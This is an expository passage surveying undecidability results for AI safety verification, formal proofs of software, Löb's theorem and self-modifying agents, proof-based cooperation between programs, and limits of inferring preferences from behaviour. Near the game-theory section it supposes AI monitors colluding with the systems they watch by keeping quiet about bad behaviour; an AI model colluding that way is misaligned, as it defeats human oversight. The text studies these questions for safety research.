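The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied a month after publication with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the proof but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, we can easily predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, though its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice because complex programs have unintended consequences.

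This reply is right about the logic, but CSER goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Very simple programs can be hard to predict without anyone intending it. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Turing machines, simple abstract computers, with only five internal states. In 2003, about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Researchers had found them by searching through all machines of that size. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a machine-checked proof, which didn't require a general method for the halting problem.

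The usual counter-reply is Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption that a general intelligence can run any program, so predicting what it will do is as hard as predicting what every program will do. But the ability to run any program does not by itself make safety undecidable. If a machine simulates any program it receives but can do nothing except show digits on a screen, we can easily prove that it never deletes a file, even though no algorithm can predict in general whether its simulations will finish. For safety to be undecidable, whether the machine does harm must depend on how the simulated program turns out. The two-step program is built to have this dependence, but a superintelligence could simulate every program and have a harmful action available without it.

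The counter-reply is stronger for AI agents that carry out instructions. Suppose an agent can accept the instruction "run this program, and when it finishes, email the whole company". No checker can predict, for every such program, whether the agent will send the email. However, a guard that inspects each email just before it leaves doesn't need to make that prediction. It still has to recognise harmful emails, which may be difficult for reasons other than the halting problem.

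### Building safety in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a guard of this kind in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They then use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Unlike Alfonseca and colleagues, they conclude that designers should build safety into a system's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

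One way to build provably safe systems is to combine components already proven safe, using only combinations that preserve safety. This yields infinitely many such systems. Another is to run the judge on every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default, which works for any model as long as the model and the judge always finish. A language model that runs in a loop as an agent may never finish, so Melo and colleagues propose adding a step counter or another mechanism that forces the agent into one of a few final states. They suggest about 32, so that human specialists could examine each one.

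They also claim that ensuring a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is true for their main example, neural networks with inputs of a fixed length, because we could in principle try every input. It is false in general. For example, a program could run *T* for *n* steps on input *n* and do something unsafe if *T* has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is unsafe on some input exactly if *T* eventually stops. A limit on running time therefore makes safety decidable only if the inputs are also limited.

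Even then, trying every input is rarely practical. A network whose input has 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Running the judge on each output as it appears avoids this problem, but the check is then only as reliable as the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge that is given only the output may also miss harm that depends on what people later do with it.

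### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith (2026) observes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone.

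The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover all inputs under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000, too many to test one by one.

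The proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. People don't have to read them, because a proof checker verifies them. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

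The project supports CSER's distinction between arbitrary and chosen programs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library. Engineers who cannot prove that a program is safe can change it until they can, whereas the checker in Rice's theorem has to classify every program as written.

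The guarantees, however, cover only 239 test programs and assume that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system is accurate. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete run of a program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Because this proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler.

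A larger limitation for alignment is that these libraries are ordinary software, and "does not crash" is easy to define precisely. A proof that an AI system won't harm people would need an equally precise definition of harm and a model of the people as well as the processor, and nobody has either. Rice's theorem isn't the reason we lack them, since it would still apply if we had both.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

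Engineers may not get to choose every version of a system that modifies itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its next version. Suppose that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can then determine, for every program, whether applying the rule once changes its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, so it requires the rule to treat two programs alike whenever they compute the same thing. Real changes to code rarely meet this condition.

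Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. An example from the same paper shows that this doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it answers every input, and let the next version answer only the input 0. The next version is then always unsafe, so predicting its safety is trivial. The only thing we can't determine in general is whether the current version is safe.

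The conclusion does hold for some rules. Suppose the next version searches through the current version's answers for a 1, and responds only once it finds one. Even if the current version answers every input, no algorithm can tell in general whether one of those answers is a 1. But a system could avoid such unpredictable changes by adopting only those that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and objects that it blocks safe changes whose proofs are too long. How much a system would lose depends on how many useful changes have short enough proofs, which the theorem doesn't determine.

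Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one general AI supervise another can't solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would have to be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The library project, however, suggests that a weak supervisor can be enough if the supervised system has to supply proofs, because a proof checker is much simpler than the model that writes them.

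The paper summarizes its results as a conflict between safety and generality, in which only "narrow" AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. But it counts as narrow any system that has stopped changing what it computes. A model that did every job better than any person would be narrow by this definition if nobody updated it, so part of the conflict comes from the definition.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

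Real computers are finite, so we could in principle check a system by going through all its possible states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single finite system but uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that it doesn't generalise. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. First-order sentences combine statements about objects and their relations using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object".

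The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program *M*, we can write a first-order sentence describing a record of *M*'s run that starts in the right state, follows *M*'s rules at each step, and ends with *M* stopping. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly if *M* stops, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly if *M* runs forever. If a program could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could run *M* while watching the list. Eventually either *M* would stop or the negation would appear, which would solve the halting problem.

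Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues cannot escape undecidability by restricting AI to finite machines that halt. A self-modifying system might move to any finite configuration, and no algorithm can certify every safety specification across all of them. This argument requires a system that can grow without limit. A system with a fixed memory limit has only finitely many configurations, and an exhaustive search could in principle cover them all.

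The difference between arbitrary and chosen cases also matters for Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The theorem rules out an algorithm that recognises every statement true in all finite structures, but designers need only the statements about their own system. Individual statements of this kind can be easy to prove. For example, "In any queue, someone is last" is true of every finite queue, though not of every infinite one.

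### From undecidability to cost

Limits on time, memory and inputs make safety decidable, but checking it can still take a lot of computation. We can find out whether a program stops within *t* steps by running it for *t* steps, and a version of Turing's argument shows that no general method is much faster. If one were, we could write a program that uses the method to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. If the prediction was that it wouldn't stop in time, the program would stop immediately, with most of its *t* steps left. The same argument applies to whether a program does something unsafe within *t* steps.

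This much computation may be acceptable, since checking one input takes about as long as simulating the system on it. The bigger problem is that a system with *n* input bits has 2^*n* possible inputs. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for checking them all, so the impossibility results here depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines undecidability with limits on running time in a "trilemma", the claim that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The trilemma follows from Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that today's language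 models aren't strictly such systems, because they work with limited text and numerical precision. For them, Agarwal relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues, who showed that checking even simple properties of a standard kind of neural network is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no method can always check these properties correctly in polynomial time.

Agarwal's other argument is meant to hold even if P = NP. Agarwal argues that a tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so an aligned and a misaligned system may behave identically on all of them. This is right for a procedure that sees only a system's outputs, but Agarwal's own definition gives the procedure the system itself. In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 if an input between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests can miss the difference between thresholds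 of 0.04 and 0.06, but a procedure that can inspect the system can read the threshold directly.

Agarwal's experiment has the same weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. A fast, sound method called interval bound propagation could certify boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but not the whole square. This shows a limit of that method, not of verification. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so checking the corners of every piece would settle the question quickly. The number of pieces can grow very fast in larger networks, which is why exact methods become impractical for them.

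The trilemma is still a useful way to classify safety claims. Exact solvers give up speed, bound propagation gives up completeness, and benchmarks and red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) give up soundness. Agarwal asks anyone who claims that a system is safe to say which of the three they have given up and what the remaining guarantee covers.

### When a cost result loses its conjecture

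P ≠ NP is weaker support for claims that AI safety cannot be verified than it may appear. It implies that no polynomial-time method solves an NP-complete problem, but it leaves open running times that grow only slightly faster than any polynomial. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks a similar gap in stating that, assuming P ≠ PSPACE, some safety specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The assumption rules out polynomial-time procedures for the hardest of these problems, but not every sub-exponential one.

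Researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show that a problem takes exponential time, until ETH was refuted in October 2026. Computational Complexity explains that the stronger hypothesis SETH is also false, because SETH implies ETH. The refutation removes the premise of any argument that verifying AI takes exponential time because 3-SAT does.

Verification hasn't become any easier in practice. Translating a question about a network into 3-SAT usually requires variables for the steps of the network's calculation as well as its input bits. The new running time depends on the total number of variables, which is much larger than the number of input bits, and OpenAI's algorithm is faster only at the impossibly large input sizes that Szeider calculated. A practical version would be valuable because the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)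 also counts solutions. Applied to a safety question, it could count the inputs that lead to unsafe behaviour, not just determine whether any exist.

Rice's theorem and Trakhtenbrot's are unconditional, like Turing's, so they would still hold even if someone proved that P = NP.

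## Löb's theorem and an agent's trust in its successors

A system that rewrites itself could try to stay safe by adopting only new versions it can prove safe. This becomes difficult when the new version will also act on proofs, because the old version must then prove that the new version's proofs are reliable. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules out such a proof in the most natural case. The theorem also lets programs that read each other's code cooperate.

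### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let □*P* be the sentence "*T* proves *P*", and let → mean "implies". Then □*P* → *P* means that if *T* proves *P*, *P* is true. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. Since *T* is consistent, it does not prove every sentence, so it cannot prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, though we might expect it to.

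The proof uses three conditions on provability:

1. If *T* proves *P*, then *T* proves □*P*. Arithmetic is enough to check a proof.
2. *T* proves that □(*P* → *Q*) and □*P* together imply □*Q*. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of *Q*.
3. *T* proves □*P* → □□*P*. This is condition 1 again, but now as a statement that *T* itself proves.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*. In words, *L* is "if this sentence has a proof, then *P*". Now suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* proves every line of this table:

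| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *L* → (□*L* → *P*) | Choice of *L* |
| 2 | □(*L* → (□*L* → *P*)) | Line 1 and condition 1 |
| 3 | □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*) | Line 2 and condition 2 |
| 4 | □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*) | Line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □*L* → □□*L* | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □*L* → □*P* | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □*L* → *P* | Line 6 and the assumption □*P* → *P* |
| 8 | *L* | Line 7, which is equivalent to *L* |
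| 9 | □*L* | Line 8 and condition 1 |
| 10 | *P* | Lines 7 and 9 |

The proof uses the assumption only in line 7, to move from "*P* has a proof" to *P* itself. Line 6 doesn't need it, because that line is only the claim that a proof of *L* would give a proof of *P*. The steps after line 7 follow quickly.

Löb's theorem answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin about the counterpart of Gödel's sentence, a sentence *H* equivalent to "this sentence has a proof". Since *T* proves □*H* → *H*, Löb's theorem implies that *T* proves *H*, so *H* is true.

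### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. Since *T* proves that 0 and 1 are different, □*P* → *P* is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", which means *T* is consistent. If *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

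This is no reason to doubt *T*, and a stronger theory can often prove that *T* is consistent. The theorem also concerns proofs of every length at once. For any fixed number *n*, *T* can prove that none of its proofs of *n* symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction, because that only requires checking a finite number of possible proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build their own successors. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

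Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. From the successor's code, the program can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then □Safe(*b*). But to approve the successor, it needs to prove that if the successor takes *b*, then Safe(*b*).

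The missing step is □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*). By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions it already proves safe. If *T* proved it for all actions, it would prove every action safe, including opening a valve on an overfull tank. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the program.

The program could do without the missing step by proving in advance that every action the successor might take is safe. But then it would have done the successor's thinking itself, and there would be little point in building a faster successor.

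The program can still prove some things about its successor. If the successor opens the valve only when a gauge reads below five bar, the program can prove this from the code and combine it with a model of the plant. The obstacle arises when the program's only reason to think an action is safe is that the successor has proved it safe.

### Handing over to weaker theories

A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₁ be the theory we get by adding to *T*, for every property *F* that arithmetic can express, the axiom "for every number *n*, if *T* proves that *n* has *F*, then *n* has *F*". A program that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*, because the added axioms supply the missing step. We can build *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way, and so on.

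But the weaker theories eventually run out. A program that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can arrange 100 handovers, after which the last version uses *T* and faces the original obstacle. Starting with a theory stronger than every *Tₙ* doesn't help, because the first successor must use some particular *Tₙ*, which leaves only *n* more handovers.

Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut. For any given height, Peano arithmetic proves that the player always beats hydras of that height. It cannot prove that the player wins at every height, but the theory built from it in the way just described can. A successor that used only Peano arithmetic would lose this result.

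Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle. One uses an endless sequence of theories, each with an axiom that conditionally asserts the correctness of the next, so no generation has to be weaker than a fixed minimum. The *n*-th theory's axiom is that if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF (the usual axioms of set theory), then the next theory's proofs are correct. If ZF is consistent, every *n* meets this condition.

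The drawback is that the first theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. If every *n* passed the check, any proof in one theory would also work in the next, so the first theory could prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem then forces it to prove that some *n* fails. An agent using this theory could hand over control indefinitely, but it would believe that ZF is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician thinks is false.

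### Proving that a proof will exist

In May 2025 James Payor posted a simpler solution on the forum LessWrong, noting that the idea had first appeared there 13 years earlier. In his example, each program decides whether to accept a chocolate and which programs to accept as successors. We want every later generation to accept the chocolate too. Accepting it stands for any behaviour we want to preserve.

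The obvious definition of a good program is one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. A program that accepts exactly those successors it can prove good in *T* is itself good, as long as *T* proves only true statements. But the program can't prove in *T* that it is good. It would need to prove "if *X* is provably good, then *X* is good" even for a program *X* that refuses the chocolate, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

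Payor changed the definition so that a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "provably", which the diagonal lemma allows. Suppose a program accepts the chocolate and accepts exactly those successors that *T* proves good in the new sense. Then every successor it accepts is provably good. *T* can prove this easily, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

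Later generations will accept the chocolate if *T* proves only true statements. Each accepted successor is then actually good, so it accepts the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors, and the same reasoning applies to them. But the program can't prove that *T* is reliable, so this argument doesn't give it a proof of what its successors will do. We have to supply that premise ourselves, which may be enough for engineers who already rely on *T*, just as they rely on a proof checker when they verify software.

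Payor describes the solution as brittle. The program won't accept a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though such a successor would be just as safe if *T* is reliable.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Löb's proof also works if □ means something other than "*T* proves". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines several logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, satisfies all three conditions and has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the language also contains self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including the false ones. KD45, a standard logic of belief, has the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction, but with self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent does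 believe one.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without condition 3, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. In the stronger logic, an agent believes *P* only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows *P*. In the weaker logic, only its knowledge has to leave that possibility open. Löb's theorem can't be derived in either logic.

However, both logics are inconsistent once the language contains the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach wants to allow. Both still have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Let *G* be equivalent to "the agent does not know *G*". If the agent knew *G*, then *G* would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know *G*. But this proves *G*, so by the rule the agent does know it. This argument doesn't use condition 3. Richard Montague published a version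 of it in 1963.

Ahrenbach's solution would not help the program in the chemical plant, because condition 3 holds automatically for proofs in a theory such as Peano arithmetic. Arithmetic is enough to check those proofs.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Löb's proof does not work if □*P* means "the agent thinks *P* is at least 90 per cent likely". If an agent assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of *P* and *P* → *Q*, the probability of *Q* may be only 80 per cent, so condition 2 fails. This blocks line 4 of the proof, which combines two statements that may both be uncertain.

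*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any agent reasoning probabilistically would leave its successors alone, and Demski and colleagues set out to find conditions under which it would. The results on probabilistic truth predicates show that some limits on self-trust remain even when an agent uses probabilities.

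Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it has the chance to change how that self will act but does not prefer to. Their agents choose actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Many agents of this kind would want to modify themselves. Suppose someone who can predict your choices perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $10. On tails, they give you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying loses $10, so the most popular decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows them would want to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay.

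Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this problem by evaluating every action from the agent's original beliefs. The agent therefore pays after heads without having to modify itself.

In UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at once. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, it never has a reason to rewrite itself, because for every policy that involves rewriting, another produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't work out all its decisions in advance. They follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of trust to cover successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

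UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, pressing red is the better choice now. The agent would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

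The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* states that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

- A self-modifying action changes the agent's choice in exactly one other situation, and it can't force further self-modification.
- Forcing a choice is worth the same as making an outwardly identical move now and then making that choice without being forced.
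- The agent is certain that the best choice in the other situation, considered alone, is also the best choice in combination with its best action now.
- The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, although it need not know which action this will produce.
- The agent expects at least as much from "whichever action turns out to be best" as from any specific action it could name. Demski and colleagues call this Faith in Joint Argmax.

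The proof compares expected values. By the second assumption, forcing a later choice is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and a choice later. The last three assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least that well by choosing later in the normal way. So the agent expects to gain nothing by forcing the choice.

Faith in Joint Argmax plays the same role as the assumption "whatever the successor proves is true" in the logical version. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimates to fall short by an amount whose average goes to zero as the agent learns.

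Even with all five assumptions, the theorem does not rule out that the agent is indifferent to self-modification and so might modify itself. The theorem also applies equally to agents with good and bad goals.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem gives a positive result in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both end up with 0.

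Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to one of them would make both defect.

A more robust program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let *P* be "two copies of this program cooperate with each other". If *P* has a proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. *T* can prove this implication, □*P* → *P*, from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves *P*, so the copies find a proof and cooperate. The same implication was the missing step in the chemical plant example, but here the program's rule makes it true.

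If *T* proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate. A player facing it also has no reason to submit a program that defects, since that would earn 0 instead of 2.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded version DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and let it search for proofs of up to *k* symbols. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, which follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved in 2016. A proof that each will find a proof about the other doesn't have to go on forever, because it only has to state that the search succeeds, not reproduce it. The space this takes grows much more slowly than *k*.

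Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large *k*, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule looks more generous than DupocBot's, because a proof that they defect is self-fulfilling in the same way.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. In their theory, exchanging the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every *k*.

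Some games remain unsolved because it can be hard to prove that a search will fail. One program, CupodTrollBot, defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent is exactly CupodBot. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot's search will fail. That search also covers proofs of up to *k* symbols, so DupocBot's proof would show within about *k* symbols that the theory has no contradiction of about that length. Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the length is fixed, but nobody knows whether one that short exists.

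The proofs are complicated enough that Duclaux and colleagues checked them in Lean, a computer proof checker. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents built on Claude. The number of possible proofs makes the programs impractical to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do.

They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which programs that scored higher became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation.

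Cooperation between AI systems can harm people. For example, an AI system that is supposed to report another's bad behaviour may cooperate with it by keeping quiet. In the simulations, letting programs know more about each other generally increased cooperation, with small exceptions when they knew very little. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other can observe, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Designers who want AI monitors to report on each other may therefore want to limit what they can learn about each other's workings.

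## Underdetermination: inferring what people want from what they do

Writing down everything people want as a reward function is hard, so many researchers would rather have an AI system infer it from what people do. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it.

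An underdetermination argument shows that observing people's behavior can't settle what they want, because two hypotheses about what they want predict exactly the same data but call for different actions. A method that uses only the data does the same thing whichever hypothesis is true, so it gets at least one of the two cases wrong. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict that data too. The reward function is identifiable only if the data and our assumptions leave exactly one candidate.

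### Cake or salad

A waiter offers Ann cake or salad, and she takes the cake. She may prefer cake and choose well, prefer salad and choose badly, or have no preference and take whichever is nearer. A friend who orders for her tomorrow should order cake in the first case, salad in the second, and either one in the third. Watching her take cake a thousand times wouldn't show whether she prefers it, because someone who prefers salad but reliably chooses badly would do the same.

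Asking Ann doesn't solve the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour. "I like cake" fits both a person who likes cake and says so and a person who likes salad and misreports it. We find the second explanation absurd because of what we already believe about people, not because of anything Ann did. It is harder to choose an explanation for a smoker who buys cigarettes every day and says every day that he wants to stop. He may want to stop and keep failing, or he may want to smoke and say otherwise to please his family.

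### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this problem as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which maps reward functions to policies and encodes all the person's skill, errors and biases. The person's policy is π = *p*(*R*). To rule out lack of data as the obstacle, they assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

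Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. It is trivial, as they note, and works because the domain contains every possible planner, including those whose output doesn't depend on the reward function. Without some restriction on planners, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

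Three of the pairs that fit are "degenerate", meaning that they put the whole policy into one half of the pair:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π regardless of the reward function | 0 for everything | She has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
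| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does |

An AI system that accepted the second pair would help Ann repeat all her mistakes. One that accepted the third would try to stop her from doing anything she chose.

Every pair also has a reversed version. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the pairs (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) produce the same behaviour from opposite goals.

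To measure how much harm this ambiguity could do, Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and co-authors. A policy's regret is how much lower its expected reward is than the best policy's. If any reward function might be the true one, then every policy the AI could follow has, under some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret.

The factor of one half comes from the reversed reward function. Let *R* be the reward function with the largest gap *M* between the best and the worst policy. If the AI's policy falls short of the best by *x* under *R*, it is *M* − *x* above the worst. Under −*R* the worst policy becomes the best, so the AI falls short by *M* − *x*. The two shortfalls add up to *M*, so at least one of them is *M*/2 or more. For Ann's friend, suppose the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so *M* is 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret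 of 1 whichever dish is right, and no other way of ordering guarantees less.

### Preferring simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't solve the problem raised by Theorem 1. The theorem alone is no more alarming than the fact that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Scientists handle that by preferring simple hypotheses, which is also the usual way around no-free-lunch theorems. The same approach might seem to work here, since "she likes salad but always picks the wrong dish" seems needlessly complicated.

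They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying *p* to *R* gives π, and this takes only a short instruction. So no pair that fits π can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, is little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.
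3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reversed version, so those two are about equally simple as well.

Whether a program is short depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair takes one character and any other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c*-reasonable if none of these constructions adds more than *c* to the length of the shortest program, and they prove steps 3 and 4 for such languages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the constructions are short in all the usual programming languages.

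These steps show that the degenerate pairs are simple, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complicated. They give three arguments for this. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what counts as a bias differ between cultures and between people, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Third, people have long searched for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

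The intricacy of biases is, by itself, weak evidence that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Ann's policy already includes what she would pay for chocolate after seeing any given number, so the degenerate pairs have to contain that information too. The difference in length depends on how much the true pair contains *beyond* the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann have a better argument. The true pair determines how far each of Ann's choices falls short of the best one, which is a complicated function of the situation. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is the same everywhere. If no short program can calculate the true shortfalls from the policy, then the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones.

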